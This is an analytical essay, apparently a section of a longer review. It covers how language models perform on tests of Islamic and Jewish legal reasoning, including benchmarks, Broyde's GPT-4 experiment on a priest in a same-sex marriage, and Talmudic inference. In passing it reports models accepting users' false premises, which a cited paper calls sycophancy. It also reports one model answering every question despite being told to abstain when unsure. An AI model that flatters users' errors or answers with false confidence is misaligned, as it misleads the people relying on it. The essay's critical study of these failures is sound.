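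For one question, Claude had to give Abu Hanifa's conditions for salam, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. Claude left out a condition in the reference answer, that the parties must know the amount of the price. It also added two conditions that are not in the reference answer, that the goods must be available and that the parties must name the place of delivery. o3 marked the answer partly correct and recorded the additions as hallucinations.

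But Hanafi law contains both conditions. Al-Marghinani's *Hidaya*, one of the school's standard manuals, requires the goods to be available from the contract until delivery. It also gives Abu Hanifa's rule that the parties must name the place of delivery when the goods are costly to carry. Claude's answer seems to have covered more Hanafi law here than the answer key did. Under the benchmark's definition, a partly correct answer can count as a hallucination because it includes something the answer key omits, so the reported hallucination rates on lists may be too high.

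The other question was why the law generally prohibits selling one debt for another. The reference answer gives two reasons, usury through delay and excessive uncertainty. Claude gave four, including both of these or something close to them, and got full marks. Extra material counted against Claude on the list question but not on this one. The same rubric is much easier to satisfy when the reference is a broad principle than when it is a list of six items. The experts' agreement with o3 shows that they applied the rubric consistently, but it doesn't show that the tasks were equally demanding.

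Some of the questions are also easy to guess. On the yes-or-no task, Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-5 by four points when both had examples, although it was far behind on almost everything else. The items ask whether a book covers a topic, and the researchers drew the topics from their notes on the books, so "yes" is probably the right answer nearly every time. The examples may just have taught the smaller model to say "yes". Reasons are harder to guess, but many rulings on sales in Islamic law aim to prevent usury or uncertainty, so a model that names both will often be right.

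Guessing can't be the whole explanation, though. Llama 3.1 8B identified the 'illah in only 29% of cases when given no examples, against GPT-5's 83%, so the stronger models have clearly learned something that the weakest has not. They may have generalised from the principles of the law to rulings they had rarely or never seen, or they may have learned the standard reasons for standard rulings, which are common in textbooks on Islamic finance. The scores are consistent with both explanations. A better question would be one where the obvious reason is wrong, such as why Abu Hanifa prohibited grape wine, because a model that answers "because it intoxicates" has guessed.

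The tasks are also easier than their names suggest. The benchmark defines the 'illah as the cause "or wisdom" behind a ruling, though jurists distinguish the two. "To prevent uncertainty" is a purpose, like sparing travellers hardship, and a jurist cannot tell from it which contracts the rule covers.

The sample question on new facts concerns a man who sells a car that he plans to buy from a dealer next week. The prompt gives the rule, that nobody may sell what he does not possess, so the model only has to apply it. The facts are also hardly new, since in the hadith behind the rule, a merchant asks the Prophet about customers who want goods he doesn't have and would have to buy in the market.

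Most importantly, marks depended on whether an answer matched the reference, not on its reasoning. The dataset contains final answers and no model chains of reasoning, so o3 received any intermediate steps only as background. Bouchekif and colleagues found basic errors behind many correct answers on inheritance, but Elmahjub and colleagues had no comparable check. If the reference answer held that hashish falls under the 'illah of wine, an answer that raised al-Qarafi's objection would be marked wrong.

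### Questions with false premises

The benchmark includes 51 questions that contain a deliberate error, which a good answer corrects first. One asks what is distinctively Maliki about a famous Hanafi work. Another assumes that a marriage needs four male witnesses, when the book requires two men, or one man and two women.

On average, the models accepted 37.25% of the false premises without examples in the prompt and 40.74% with them. With examples, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86.27%, GPT-5 accepted 17.65%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 7.84%. Five of the nine models accepted more than 40%, although the paper's summary gives the number as six.

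Elmahjub and colleagues treat this as sycophancy, but it may be closer to ignorance. Of the 51 errors, 45 concern the school, author or date of a book, and a model that has never learned who wrote a book can't correct a user who gets it wrong. They report a strong correlation (−0.87) between accepting false premises and overall performance, which would fit either explanation. The correlation is also partly built into the scoring, because the percentages for four of the tasks only match if the trick questions are counted.

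A test closer to the concerns of reformers would use premises that are disputed rather than false. For example, a user might assert that Quran 4:129 makes the condition in 4:3 impossible to meet. A model should neither correct this as an error nor accept it as established. Testing whether a model knows who wrote medieval books does not show whether it can do this.

### What the other tests of fiqh measure

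*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiqhQA, a benchmark that measures retrieval. Models must give the ruling of each of the four Sunni schools on 120 questions, mostly about worship, in English and Arabic, for a total of 960 items. *LLMs and Islamic Fiqh*, a study of GPT-4 and the Arabic-focused ALLaM on questions from Maliki sources, seems to measure mainly retrieval and some application. GPT-4 did better throughout, but both models struggled with rulings that depend on context, and their answers changed with the wording of the question. *IslamicMMLU* also measures mostly retrieval, but 810 of its fiqh questions test application by requiring a model to combine several facts, for instance to work out whether an act invalidates a prayer. None of the three tests extension or revision.

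On FiqhQA, GPT-4o did best in English, with 46% of its answers fully correct. In Arabic it fell to 28%, level with the much smaller Fanar, even though the questions were originally in Arabic. GPT-4o's English score was 56% for the Hanafi school and 37% for the Maliki. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because the web has more Hanafi material. These results are somewhat circular because GPT-4o also drafted the questions and answers and graded the responses. Human reviewers checked the drafts and a tenth of the grades.

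The researchers also told models to say "I don't know" if they had any doubt, and added that they would go to jail for a wrong answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the Arabic questions and got about 1% wrong. GPT-4o, given the same warning in English, answered every question and got almost half wrong. The models in *IslamicLegalBench* also rarely declined to answer, each doing so on fewer than 4% of the questions.

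A test of rulings can leave out the reasoning behind them. One FiqhQA question, for example, is whether Muslims may hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet did so for the Negus, the king of Abyssinia. Hanafis and Malikis regard this as a privilege that belonged to the Prophet alone, while Shafi'is and Hanbalis reply that anyone who claims it was a privilege must prove it. The schools are arguing about whether a precedent extends to new cases, and a reformer would need to make the same kind of argument. But a model can get full marks by remembering which schools allow the prayer. Atif and colleagues themselves regard answering entirely new questions, which requires ijtihad, as the greater challenge.

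The leading models in these tests all date from 2025 or earlier. *IslamicMMLU* includes some of the newest among the 26 models it tested. Gemini 3 Flash came first, averaging 93.8% across questions on the Qur'an, hadith and fiqh, ahead of GPT-5 at 89.9%. GPT-5 scored more than 20 points lower on *IslamicLegalBench*, where it had to write most of its answers instead of choosing from four options. Newer models have probably improved at recall, which would raise their scores on all of these tests without showing whether they can extend a ruling.

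*Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2026) sorts the models' failures into six categories and derives criteria for evaluating each one. Each category pairs a concept from classical jurisprudence with a known type of machine-learning failure. The paper offers a research agenda and does not measure how often the failures occur.

Classical jurists distinguish rulings that rest on definitive proof from those that rest on probable proof. The prohibition of grape wine is definitive, whereas an 'illah inferred by elimination is normally only probable. A reformer most needs to know this difference, because jurists regard probable rulings as open to fresh ijtihad and definitive ones as closed. A reader cannot see it if a language model states both with equal confidence.

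## A priest in a same-sex marriage as a new question in Jewish law

The tests of Islamic law graded models against answers that jurists had already given. Michael Broyde, a law professor at Emory University who once directed the Beth Din of America, a rabbinical court, instead looked for a question of Jewish law that almost nobody had written about. In the spring of 2023 he put it to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. He published his report, *AI and Jewish Law* (Broyde, 2025), in *Diné Israel*, a Tel Aviv University journal.

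### The question and its earlier answers

A kohen, or priest, is a man descended through his father's line from Aaron, the brother of Moses. Priests have had few duties since the Romans destroyed the Temple, but they still raise their hands in synagogue and bless the congregation with words from Numbers 6. Broyde asked whether a priest who is married to a man may give this blessing. Jewish law prohibits sex between men, and Broyde assumes that married couples have a sexual relationship.

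Broyde calls this "a matter of first impression", a lawyer's phrase for a question that no court has decided. That slightly overstates how new it is, since a footnote in the English draft of his own answer, *May a Kohen in a Same-Sex Relationship Duchen?* (Broyde, 2023), lists several earlier opinions. Rabbi Harel advised a man in this position to leave the room before the blessing. Rabbi Shmuel David, the chief rabbi of Afula in Israel, permitted such men to bless. Rabbi Yisrael Pesach Feinhandler, in a collection dated 5779 (2018–19), also thought the law allowed it, citing a passage that Broyde relies on too, but opposed it in practice as a desecration of God's name.

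The central argument and a serious objection to it had therefore been published before Broyde asked GPT-4, but in obscure Hebrew works that he did not give to the model.

### Why the law lets him bless

Broyde published his answer in Hebrew in the journal *Tehumin* in 2024. He concludes that the priest may give the blessing, by roughly these steps:

1. Every priest has a duty to bless the people. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, wrote that nobody should tell a wicked man to add to his wickedness by neglecting a commandment.
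2. The blessing doesn't depend on the priest's merit, because God says in Numbers 6:27, "I will bless them."
3. Sins in general therefore do not disqualify a priest. The exceptions include killing and idolatry.
4. Offences against the special rules for priests also disqualify him. A priest may not marry a divorced woman, for example, though other Jewish men may.
5. The prohibition on sex between men binds all Jewish men. It is not a special rule for priests, so breaking it does not disqualify him.

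The second step dates back to the Jerusalem Talmud. In a passage quoted in the Jewish Theological Seminary's *The Problem with Priests*, Rav Huna imagines someone objecting that a priest has had illicit sex or shed blood and asking, "and now he is going to bless us?" The reply is that priests pronounce God's name and God does the blessing.

The results can look odd. A priest who marries a divorcee loses the right to bless, while a priest who robs a bank and doesn't repent keeps it. Broyde accepts this because he thinks the law penalises a priest for violating his priesthood, and robbing a bank, however wicked, is forbidden to all Jews, not just priests.

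Priests also lose the right to bless over many sexual relationships that are forbidden to everyone, but Broyde argues that this usually happens for a technical reason. A woman who has had certain forbidden relations becomes a *zonah*, whom priests in particular may not marry, so the relationship also breaks a special rule for priests. The category has no male counterpart, so this reasoning does not apply to a priest who is married to a man.

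The fourth step has the most interesting history. The Talmud disqualifies a priest in a forbidden marriage from serving in the Temple, but most medieval authorities didn't say whether he could still bless a congregation. Isaac Abuhav, a fifteenth-century Spanish rabbi, held that he could not, because a priest married to a divorcee "is in a state of rebellion at all times". Joseph Karo, the sixteenth-century author of the *Shulchan Arukh*, the standard code of Jewish law, adopted this view.

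A strict rabbi could try to use Abuhav's reason and argue that if continuous rebellion disqualifies a priest, a priest in a same-sex marriage should not bless either, because he is also in continuous breach of the law. Later authorities explain the rule differently, saying that a priest loses his privileges because he has violated the holiness of the priesthood. Their explanation fits the other rulings better, since Karo's code lets other habitual sinners bless, and the *Mishnah Berurah*, an influential commentary on it, applies this even to those who have not repented. But the authorities do disagree about the reason for the rule, much as Rashi and the Rash disagree over the prosbul.

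### The case against, and a community's power to forbid

Broyde builds the main argument for the strict view from two sources. Moshe Feinstein, perhaps the most influential American authority on Jewish law in the twentieth century, wrote that nobody naturally desires homosexual sex, so people who engage in it do so to rebel against God. The *Peri Megadim*, an eighteenth-century commentary, treats a Jew who breaks even one law out of defiance as a non-Jew when counting a prayer quorum. Together they imply that a man in an open same-sex relationship can't bless the congregation.

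Broyde rejects both premises. He thinks Feinstein's claim about desire is scientifically mistaken, and that most authorities, including Feinstein himself, did not accept the rule in the *Peri Megadim*. Jewish law already distinguishes people who sin from desire from people who sin from defiance, and Broyde uses scientific evidence from outside the tradition only to decide which group these men belong to.

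Another strict argument starts from the three sins that a Jew must die rather than commit: idolatry, murder and forbidden sexual relations. The first two disqualify a priest, so the third might too. Joel Sirkis, a seventeenth-century commentator, rejected this argument because no biblical verse disqualifies a priest for sexual sins. *Magen Giborim*, a later commentary, accepts it, but Broyde reports that most authorities do not.

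Even if the law permits the blessing, a community may be able to prevent it. Under the principle of *migdar milta* (literally "fencing the matter in"), rabbis can forbid something permitted because the times require it. Feinstein discussed this power in a letter about priests who break the Sabbath. In his view, the law did not disqualify them, but it might be better not to let them bless. The rabbi could stop them without making anyone sin, because a priest breaks no commandment by staying away if he has not been told to come up.

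Broyde leaves this decision to local rabbis. In one example, a son in a same-sex marriage visits his parents for a festival, and he and his father both want to give the blessing together. In another, a gay public figure arrives at the synagogue wearing a pink prayer shawl. Broyde thinks there is more reason to consider a restriction in the second case. He also doubts that excluding such priests would discourage anyone from entering a same-sex marriage, which weakens the usual justification for a fence of this kind.

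An Orthodox blogger starts from the opposite position in *Openly Gay Jews* (2025) but reaches a similar point. He is inclined to stop an openly gay priest from blessing if the man flagrantly violates the law, but he concedes that the law seems to allow the blessing and admits that he can't reconcile the two. Rabbi Mordechai Willig likewise told Broyde in May 2023 that the law generally permitted the blessing and that the crucial issue was *migdar milta*. A good answer to Broyde's question would therefore have to separate the law's rules about the priest from what a community may do about him.

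### Five answers from GPT-4

A draft of *AI and Jewish Law* dated 30 May 2023 already contains GPT-4's answers, so Broyde ran the experiment before he published his own conclusion, although he had already written it. He first gave GPT-4 the Hebrew sources from his article, one passage at a time, leaving out those of fewer than 20 words, and asked it to translate each for an audience of experts. He then made five requests.

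| Request | Conclusion of the answer | Broyde's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 words on whether the priest may bless | He "may technically still be allowed" to | Good, with the core reasoning in place |
| Regenerate the answer | Possibly, but a rabbi must decide | The best answer, though it missed a central point |
| "Even more complex analysis" | None; much depends on the community | Went further than the sources |
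| About 2,500 words | Many authorities would probably find him ineligible | Less good |
| The strongest case for prohibiting it, in about 1,000 words | There are strong reasons to prohibit it | A good reply to its own view |

The first answer reaches the right conclusion, but its reasoning is slightly wrong. GPT-4 wrote that same-sex relations are a serious sin but do not change a person's status, unlike publicly breaking the Sabbath or marrying a prohibited woman. The codes classify sins differently. For marriages, the test is whether the offence is specific to priests. GPT-4 listed such offences as disqualifying but never said that the prohibition on sex between men applies to everyone.

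It did say so in the second answer. It cited the *Shulchan Arukh HaRav*, a later code, for the rule that even illicit sexual relations don't disqualify a priest. It also gave the exception for offences specific to priests and noted that same-sex relations are prohibited to all Jewish men. These were all the premises it needed to decide whether the exception applied, but it concluded that this was "uncertain".

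Broyde notes in a footnote that GPT-4 presented three of its other sources, the *Arukh HaShulchan*, *Piskei Teshuvot* and *Yalkut Yosef*, as though they were in tension, although all three seem to permit the blessing for any priest who is not in a sexual relationship uniquely forbidden to priests. This is a large omission for the best answer of the set, because the missing point is the conclusion of Broyde's own argument.

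In the third answer, GPT-4 added that a priest is disqualified if the public despises him, and attributed this to *Yalkut Yosef*. Broyde's article quotes the condition about hatred from *Piskei Teshuvot*. The passages it quotes from *Yalkut Yosef* allow a priest to bless even when people grumble about his serious sins. GPT-4 may have confused the two sources.

The third answer also distinguishes homosexual acts from being homosexual. Broyde says GPT-4 must have derived this distinction on its own, since it isn't directly in the sources he uploaded. That seems unlikely, because GPT-4 credited the distinction to "some modern halachic authorities", and it is common in Orthodox writing on the subject. The blogger in *Openly Gay Jews*, for example, begins with it.

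Broyde says that GPT-4 did "less well" in the long essay, but on the next page he calls the essay "even more nuanced and complex". The first judgement is better. The essay is much shorter than he requested, cites none of the uploaded codes, and attributes views to "some interpretations" and "another opinion" without naming anyone. It also leans towards prohibition, so GPT-4 had moved from a qualified yes to a probable no without receiving any new sources. One possible reason, which Broyde does not consider, is that GPT-4 could process only a limited amount of text at once, and the translations may have fallen outside that limit as the conversation grew.

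### The opposing case and its Talmudic citation

When asked for the strongest case against, GPT-4 argued that a man is born a priest and remains one, but can lose the privilege of blessing through bad behaviour. It cited the Talmud, "Berachot 32a", for cases in which priests lose the privilege because of "various transgressions".

The citation is wrong, and the mistake matters to the argument. The relevant passage is at 32b, and it concerns only one offence. As translated in Sefaria's *Laws of the Priestly Blessing*, Rabbi Yohanan says that a priest who has killed someone may not lift his hands in the blessing, because in Isaiah God refuses to look at hands "full of blood".

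GPT-4's argument required a general rule that serious sins disqualify a priest. The passage gives only a narrow rule based on its own verse, and Sirkis relied on this to defend the lenient position. Peninei Halakha's *A Kohen Who Has Killed Is Ineligible to Ascend the Duchan* adds that authorities disagree about whether even a killer may bless again after he repents. Broyde does not mention the error, although his own article gives the correct page. He praises GPT-4's conclusion that serious sins can disqualify a priest "according to several authorities", which rests partly on that error.

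The answer also leaves out the strict arguments in Broyde's article. It doesn't mention the distinction between defiance and desire, the *Peri Megadim*, or the three sins that a Jew must die rather than commit. If Broyde had uploaded those passages by then, as his description suggests, GPT-4 failed to use the best material it had. A rabbi who opposed the blessing would have found little in the answer to use against Broyde.

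### Marit ayin

In GPT-4's opposing case, Broyde was most impressed by the use of *marit ayin*, the appearance of wrongdoing, a concept he had not supplied. According to the argument, letting the priest bless the congregation could create this problem because congregants might think that Jewish law approves of his marriage.

In the Talmud, *marit ayin* is mainly about permitted acts that look like forbidden ones. For example, a man whose clothes get soaked on the Sabbath should not spread them out to dry where people can see, because they may think he washed them. The priest's situation is different because nobody mistakes either the permitted blessing or the forbidden relationship for something else. GPT-4 stretched the term to cover public perception in general.

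Broyde calls the argument poor by Talmudic standards but socially useful, and says it resembles the way people in the Orthodox community sometimes use the term. He nevertheless treats it as a sign of "aspects of reasoning" and praises it as a form of *migdar milta*.

This reading is generous. A model trained on web pages would probably pick up the colloquial sense of a term, so using it loosely is at least as good evidence of imitation as of reasoning. An anonymous reviewer for the journal similarly suggested that GPT-4 could have learned to connect *marit ayin* with this topic from a Reddit discussion or from a 2014 Times of Israel post about being Orthodox, celibate and gay. Broyde replied that, wherever the concept came from, no one had applied it to this case before. That may be true, but a new application is only useful if the concept fits. *Migdar milta* does fit, and Feinstein's letter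 about it is among the sources in Broyde's article.

Broyde also gives GPT-4 some credit for its reluctance to rule. He compares this with Feinstein's warning that a rabbi must understand a ruling before he applies it, which draws on the same Talmudic passage about reciters who "erode the world". But developers train chatbots to add cautions to answers on sensitive subjects, and GPT-4 advises consulting a rabbi in good and bad answers alike. We can therefore infer very little from this advice about whether GPT-4 understood the sources.

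### The run without sources, and Weiner's objection

The most useful part of the experiment came from Paul Wolpe, Broyde's colleague at Emory, who used his own account to ask GPT-4 almost the same question without supplying any sources. The answer cited no legal codes and treated ritual purity as a key requirement. Its conclusion was that traditional Jews might disqualify the priest and progressive Jews might not. Broyde judged it "almost worthless as a matter of Jewish law".

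The comparison is some evidence against contamination. If GPT-4 had memorised a discussion of this question, some trace of it would probably have appeared in Wolpe's answer, but that answer does not mention the rule about offences specific to priests. GPT-4 therefore seems to have taken the rule from the sources that Broyde uploaded and connected it with the new case, which is more than retrieval.

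Broyde concludes more broadly that a model with a big enough database of Jewish law could derive new rules from it. Broyde's friend Steven Weiner had objected, before Wolpe's run, that Broyde had done much of the work himself by choosing the sources. There are "zillions" of texts about the blessing and zillions more about homosexuality, and a scholar has to work out which ones matter. A model given a short selection is doing something closer to a reading-comprehension exercise.

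In an earlier essay version of *AI and Jewish Law*, Broyde accepted this, but replied that GPT-4 had also analysed the sources and added to them, and that having them selected might help less as databases grew. In the journal version, he says that testing the objection would take further experiments, with a fuller database and no expert choosing the texts.

Weiner could have made his point more strongly. Broyde's article includes two passages from the *Shulchan Arukh HaRav*. According to one, even sexual immorality does not prevent a priest from blessing. According to the other, a priest may still bless after violating a commandment that binds priests and other Jews equally, but not after violating one specific to priests. A reader who has both passages only needs to add that the prohibition on sex between men binds everyone. GPT-4 stated this in its second answer but still did not conclude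 that the priest could bless. Although the question was new, most of the reasoning was already in the codes, so answering it is close to application, with a short step of extension at the end.

The choice of texts may also have affected GPT-4's conclusion. Broyde collected these texts for an article arguing that the priest may bless. He included opposing sources, but most of the passages support his side. Someone who wanted to prohibit the blessing could have chosen different texts, and it would have been interesting to see whether they changed GPT-4's first answer.

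RavGPT, a chatbot that claimed to specialise in Jewish law, also told Broyde that the priest could not bless, because priests must meet a higher standard of holiness and may not marry divorcees or converts. Broyde calls this plainly wrong. RavGPT had treated a prohibition that binds all Jewish men as a special rule for priests, a confusion that the codes guard against. But Broyde did not give RavGPT his sources, so its failure doesn't show that it was worse than GPT-4 at reading them.

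### One question and one grader

Broyde compares judging the answers to grading law school exams and admits that it is "somewhat subjective". He was the only grader, he knew that GPT-4 had written every answer, and he used no written marking scheme. He had already drafted his own conclusion, so an answer that agreed with him would look better reasoned. Blind grading by several rabbis would have reduced this risk.

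He did not simply reward agreement, since his favourite was the second answer, which was less definite than the first. He also published all the answers in full, so readers can check his verdicts against them. The copy of *AI and Jewish Law* on the journal's website adds "although incompletely" to his judgement that GPT-4's rabbinic reasoning did not seem too far-fetched, which makes it slightly more cautious than the other version.

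Broyde also made his requests in sequence within one conversation, asking for a second attempt, then more complexity, then more length. Since he ran each request only once, we can't tell whether GPT-4 improved on its first answer or the second attempt was just luckier. The experiment supports the modest claim that in 2023 GPT-4 could read a selection of difficult legal texts and find the rule that mattered, though it applied the rule unreliably.

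GPT-4 is now several generations old, and Broyde writes that a follow-up article on newer systems would be valuable. The follow-up would need a different question, because his article, his reasoning and GPT-4's answers are all online, and a newer model could answer the original question well by paraphrasing him.

### New questions and new principles

Broyde expected an unusual question to be a hard test, and he compares it to chess. Chess programs easily beat him, but he says he does much better when the knights and bishops swap starting places, because the computer has no database of moves for that variant. However, strong chess programs also beat the best human players from shuffled starting positions, where memorised openings don't help, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. How hard a new problem is for a machine depends on how much of the solution the machine can work out from what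 it already has.

Broyde makes a better distinction near the end of his article. He expects models to become very good at answering new questions that require finding existing opinions, weighing them and drawing inferences from them. But some questions have no real literature, and to answer those a scholar has to read the Talmud and its medieval commentators in a new way and discover a principle that nobody had stated. Broyde thinks Jewish law needs such "eureka moments" to develop, and that we have no way of knowing whether AI will ever supply them. He treats whether a machine could issue a binding ruling (psak) as a further question, which depends on what one thinks a ruling is.

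He makes a similar distinction among American judges. He can imagine AI replacing federal appeals judges, who follow precedent and work from a written record. He thinks AI is unlikely to replace trial judges, who assess witnesses in person, or Supreme Court justices, who decide when to change the rules.

His doubt about new principles is reasonable, but his experiment provides no evidence for or against it. By his own account, he tested a question whose answer could be derived from existing sources. The permissive conclusion leaves every settled ruling in place, including the prohibition on sex between men, though it may sound like reform. The closest thing to a eureka moment in this area of law came in the fifteenth century, when Abuhav used a rule about service in the Temple, which no longer existed, to decide who could bless the congregation in a synagogue. By the time GPT-4 received that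 rule, Karo had adopted it and later authorities had explained which sins it covered.

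## Talmudic inference and the rabbinic ordination exam

Before a model could discover a new principle of the kind Broyde has in mind, it would have to follow Talmudic argument, which has its own forms of inference and often ends without a ruling.

### How a Talmudic discussion proceeds

A Talmudic discussion usually starts with a claim, often a line of the Mishnah. Someone objects that an authoritative source contradicts it. Someone else answers with a distinction, for example that the source concerns a different kind of case. Others then challenge the distinction, and the exchange continues until an answer survives or the rabbis move on.

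Other discussions start with an open question. In one that the Steinsaltz Center translates, a man sets someone else's dog on a third person, and the rabbis ask whether the dog's owner is liable. Perhaps the owner isn't liable because he did nothing to the dog, or is liable because he shouldn't have kept an animal he knew others could provoke. These reasons are more useful to a later judge than a bare answer because they also bear on cases like that of someone who leaves a loaded gun where a visitor can pick it up.

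Later authorities decide which opinion to follow, but practising rabbis still want to see the argument. Koppel, who heads the Israeli laboratory Dicta, writes in *Post 9* that when the laboratory built a system to answer halakhic questions, it found that "Rabbis wanted sources, not answers".

### Rabbi Tarfon's argument about the ox

Ravina's argument about the snake and the reptile was a kal va-homer, an inference that what holds in one case must hold all the more in another. The standard example, from *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 2 Mishnah 5*, concerns an ox that attacks another animal.

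The rabbis sort damage by animals into types. "Tooth" is damage from eating, "foot" is damage from trampling, and goring also covers pushing, biting and kicking. For an ox with no record of goring, they agreed on what the owner pays in three cases out of four:

| Type of damage | In a public place | On the injured party's land |
|---|---|---|
| Tooth and foot | Nothing | Full damages |
| Goring | Half damages | ? |

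The Sages, the majority, put half damages in the empty cell. Rabbi Tarfon, who taught around 100 CE, put full damages there, and he began by comparing the two places. For tooth and foot, the owner pays nothing in public but full damages on the injured party's land, so the law is stricter on the land. For goring, he already pays half damages in public, so on the land he should surely pay full damages.

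The Sages replied *dayo*, "it is enough", meaning that the conclusion of a kal va-homer may not exceed the case it starts from, so the owner also pays half the damages for goring on the land. They had a point, because comparing the places shows only that the owner pays at least half there.

Rabbi Tarfon then compared the types of damage. In public, goring requires a higher payment than tooth and foot. On the land, tooth and foot require full payment, so goring must require at least that much, and *x* = 1. The Sages again said *dayo*. This reply looks weaker, since the conclusion no longer exceeds the case Rabbi Tarfon starts from. They reasoned that the argument still depends on the half payment for goring in public, because without it nobody would know that goring is the stricter type. For the Sages, *dayo* limits the conclusion to the lower of the payments the argument relies on.

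### The dispute over the limit

The Talmud's discussion, which Hadran's *Bava Kamma 25* gives in translation, opens with the objection that Rabbi Tarfon should not be able to reject *dayo*, because it comes from the Torah. In Numbers 12, God punishes Moses' sister Miriam and says that if her father had spat in her face, she would have hidden in shame for seven days. According to an early rabbinic teaching, a rebuke from God should therefore have meant fourteen days, but *dayo* capped the punishment at seven, so God shut her out of the camp for only seven days.

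Rabbi Tarfon accepts *dayo* unless it would cancel everything the inference adds. In Miriam's case, the inference produces fourteen days and *dayo* removes seven, leaving seven. In the ox's case, the Torah already requires half damages. The inference adds the other half, and *dayo* would remove all of that addition.

The rabbis then supply the Sages' renewed objection. The verse itself contains the words "seven days", so in Miriam's case too, the inference added only seven more days, which *dayo* then removed. Rabbi Tarfon could answer that this verse is there to teach *dayo*. The Sages could reply that another verse repeats the seven days. He would then say that the repetition makes *dayo* a general rule, in case anyone thought God had applied it only out of respect for Moses.

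The defence of Rabbi Tarfon works only if the Torah's half payment already covers goring on the injured party's land. Bartenura, a fifteenth-century commentator on the Mishnah, says that it does. The Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Kamma 25a-b* (2016) says that this case does not appear in the Torah. If that is right, then even after *dayo* had reduced it, the inference would still establish that the owner owes half, and Rabbi Tarfon would have no reason to reject the limit.

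Rav Pappa, a student of Abaye, next looks for an authority who rejects *dayo* altogether. He cites a teaching on ritual impurity whose author draws a kal va-homer without limiting it. Abaye again distinguishes the case, because applying *dayo* there would have meant that the inference added nothing. Another rabbi cites a teaching about a mat, but Abaye had explained that its author reached his ruling in a different way. Neither text proves that anyone rejected *dayo* completely.

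Bartenura reports that the law on what the owner of the ox pays follows the Sages. The rabbis therefore spent much of the passage making a rejected opinion consistent, which does not settle the payment.

A model can answer "half damages" by recalling the text. To reason as the rabbis do, it would have to draw the inference, account for the limit *dayo* places on it, and identify the disagreement between Rabbi Tarfon and the Sages about when that limit applies. The ox case is too well known to test this, but a tester could use invented laws. For example, a town might have no fine for littering by day, a 100-coin fine for littering at night, and a 50-coin fine for noise by day. The tester would then ask the model what the fine for noise at night should be.

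If the town's code says nothing about noise at night, the Sages and Rabbi Tarfon should both set the fine at 50 coins, because the inference still establishes that there is a fine. If the code already fines noise 50 coins at any hour, the Sages should still say 50, but Rabbi Tarfon should say 100. A model that gives the same disagreement in both versions has probably memorised the dispute without understanding it.

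### A formal method for filling the empty cell

In *Analysis of the Talmudic Argumentum A Fortiori Inference Rule (Kal-Vachomer)*, Abraham, Gabbay and Schild (2009) turned the Talmud's a fortiori inference into an algorithm. They recorded known rulings as ones and zeros in a matrix and left the unknown ruling blank. The algorithm fills the blank with a one or a zero, or marks it undecided.

Abraham stresses in his lectures that a kal va-homer is not a binding deduction, unlike the inference that two hundred includes one hundred. The argument rests on three known rulings and a hidden assumption about which case is stricter, and an opponent can dispute the assumption without denying the rulings. The algorithm tests the assumption by looking for the simplest way to complete the matrix.

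In the ox case, 1 means the owner pays something and 0 means he pays nothing. Tooth and foot get 0 in public and 1 on the land, while goring gets 1 in public and an unknown value on the land. If the unknown value is 1, goring is at least as strict as tooth and foot in both places, and a single ranking explains the whole table. If it is 0, goring is stricter in public but more lenient on the land, which requires a more complicated explanation, so 1 is the simpler answer.

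An opponent could refute the argument by adding a situation in which tooth and foot are the stricter type. Then neither type is stricter in every situation, whatever goes in the blank. In Abraham's account, a refutation makes the possible ways of filling the blank equally good.

This simple version can show that the owner pays but not how much, and the dispute over *dayo* is about the amount. Abraham lists *dayo* among the problems for such a theory. Someone also has to decide which cases belong in the matrix, much as Broyde chose the texts for GPT-4. A language model might select the cases and leave the inference to a program, like the runner-up in the 2026 inheritance competition. But selecting the cases is probably harder, since a refutation depends on remembering a case that nobody has mentioned yet.

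### The ordination exam

No peer-reviewed benchmark appears to test Talmudic argument, and Jewish law appears to have no equivalent of *IslamicLegalBench*. Academic work on rabbinic texts has concentrated on language. *Introducing BEREL* (2022) presents a model trained on rabbinic Hebrew, which mixes in Aramaic and has unpredictable spelling, and tests whether the model can distinguish words that are spelled the same. *Esperimenti sull'uso dei LLM per la traduzione del Talmud babilonese* (2025) tests models as aids for translating the Talmud into Italian. Apart from Broyde's experiment, the tests of reasoning are hobbyists' blog posts, which are weak evidence.

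Some of these bloggers used the exams of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. Candidates for ordination (*semikhah*) take them, and people must pass them to hold public-sector jobs with Jewish religious authority, such as checking that restaurants follow the dietary laws. Religion Watch's *Israeli court ruling adds momentum to women's rabbinical activity in Orthodox Judaism* notes that passing does not itself ordain anyone. Women first sat the exams in April 2026, according to Religion News Service's *Despite obstructions, Israeli women sit for rabbinate exams in a historic first* (2026). A reader who wrote to Abraham's website complained that the exams reward memorising tens of thousands of details over understanding the principles in the Talmud, which would mean they mainly test retrieval.

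*LLM Semicha, Part I*, a blog post apparently from early 2025, tested three models on a rabbinic ordination exam. It gives results for only the first part of one question. Judging by the blogger's comments, this part asked why a forbidden item that will later become permitted does not lose its identity in a mixture. Other forbidden food often does when the amount is small, and the mixture is then permitted. The standard example of the exception is an egg laid on a festival, which nobody may eat until the festival is over.

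The blogger marked the answers out of ten against a published answer:

| Model | Score | Main criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without search | 3 | Right general idea; wrong reason for the Ran; a source the blogger could not find |
| "ChatGPT 3o mini" (probably OpenAI's o3-mini), with search | 0 | Wrong concept, about which taste is stronger; wrong section of the *Shulchan Arukh* |
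| DeepSeek R1, with search | 0 | Imprecise reason; a disputed example; wrong section; a non-existent medieval comment |

Claude's most interesting mistake concerns the Ran, a fourteenth-century Spanish commentator. Rashi reasons that the egg will be permitted later, so people can wait. The Ran reasons that the forbidden egg is too similar to the permitted ones to lose its identity among them. Claude gave the Ran a reason that sounded like Rashi's. The mistake matters because the two reasons could lead to different rulings. If the egg ends up in a food quite unlike it, the Ran's reason no longer applies, but Rashi's still might.

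The scores mean little, because one person graded one answer from each model without a published marking scheme. He gave DeepSeek zero points even though he thought its explanation was "broadly in the right direction", but gave Claude three for a correct general idea. Several of his criticisms concern missing or wrong citations. Brand reports in *From Hallucination to Precision* that models can now consult Sefaria's library directly, which may help with citations. But both models that scored zero had web search and still cited the wrong section.

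The evidence for the opposite claim, that GPT can pass the ordination exams, is no better. A July 2023 YUTorah lecture is titled *GPT Can Pass the Rabanut Semicha Exams*, but its listing gives no scores.

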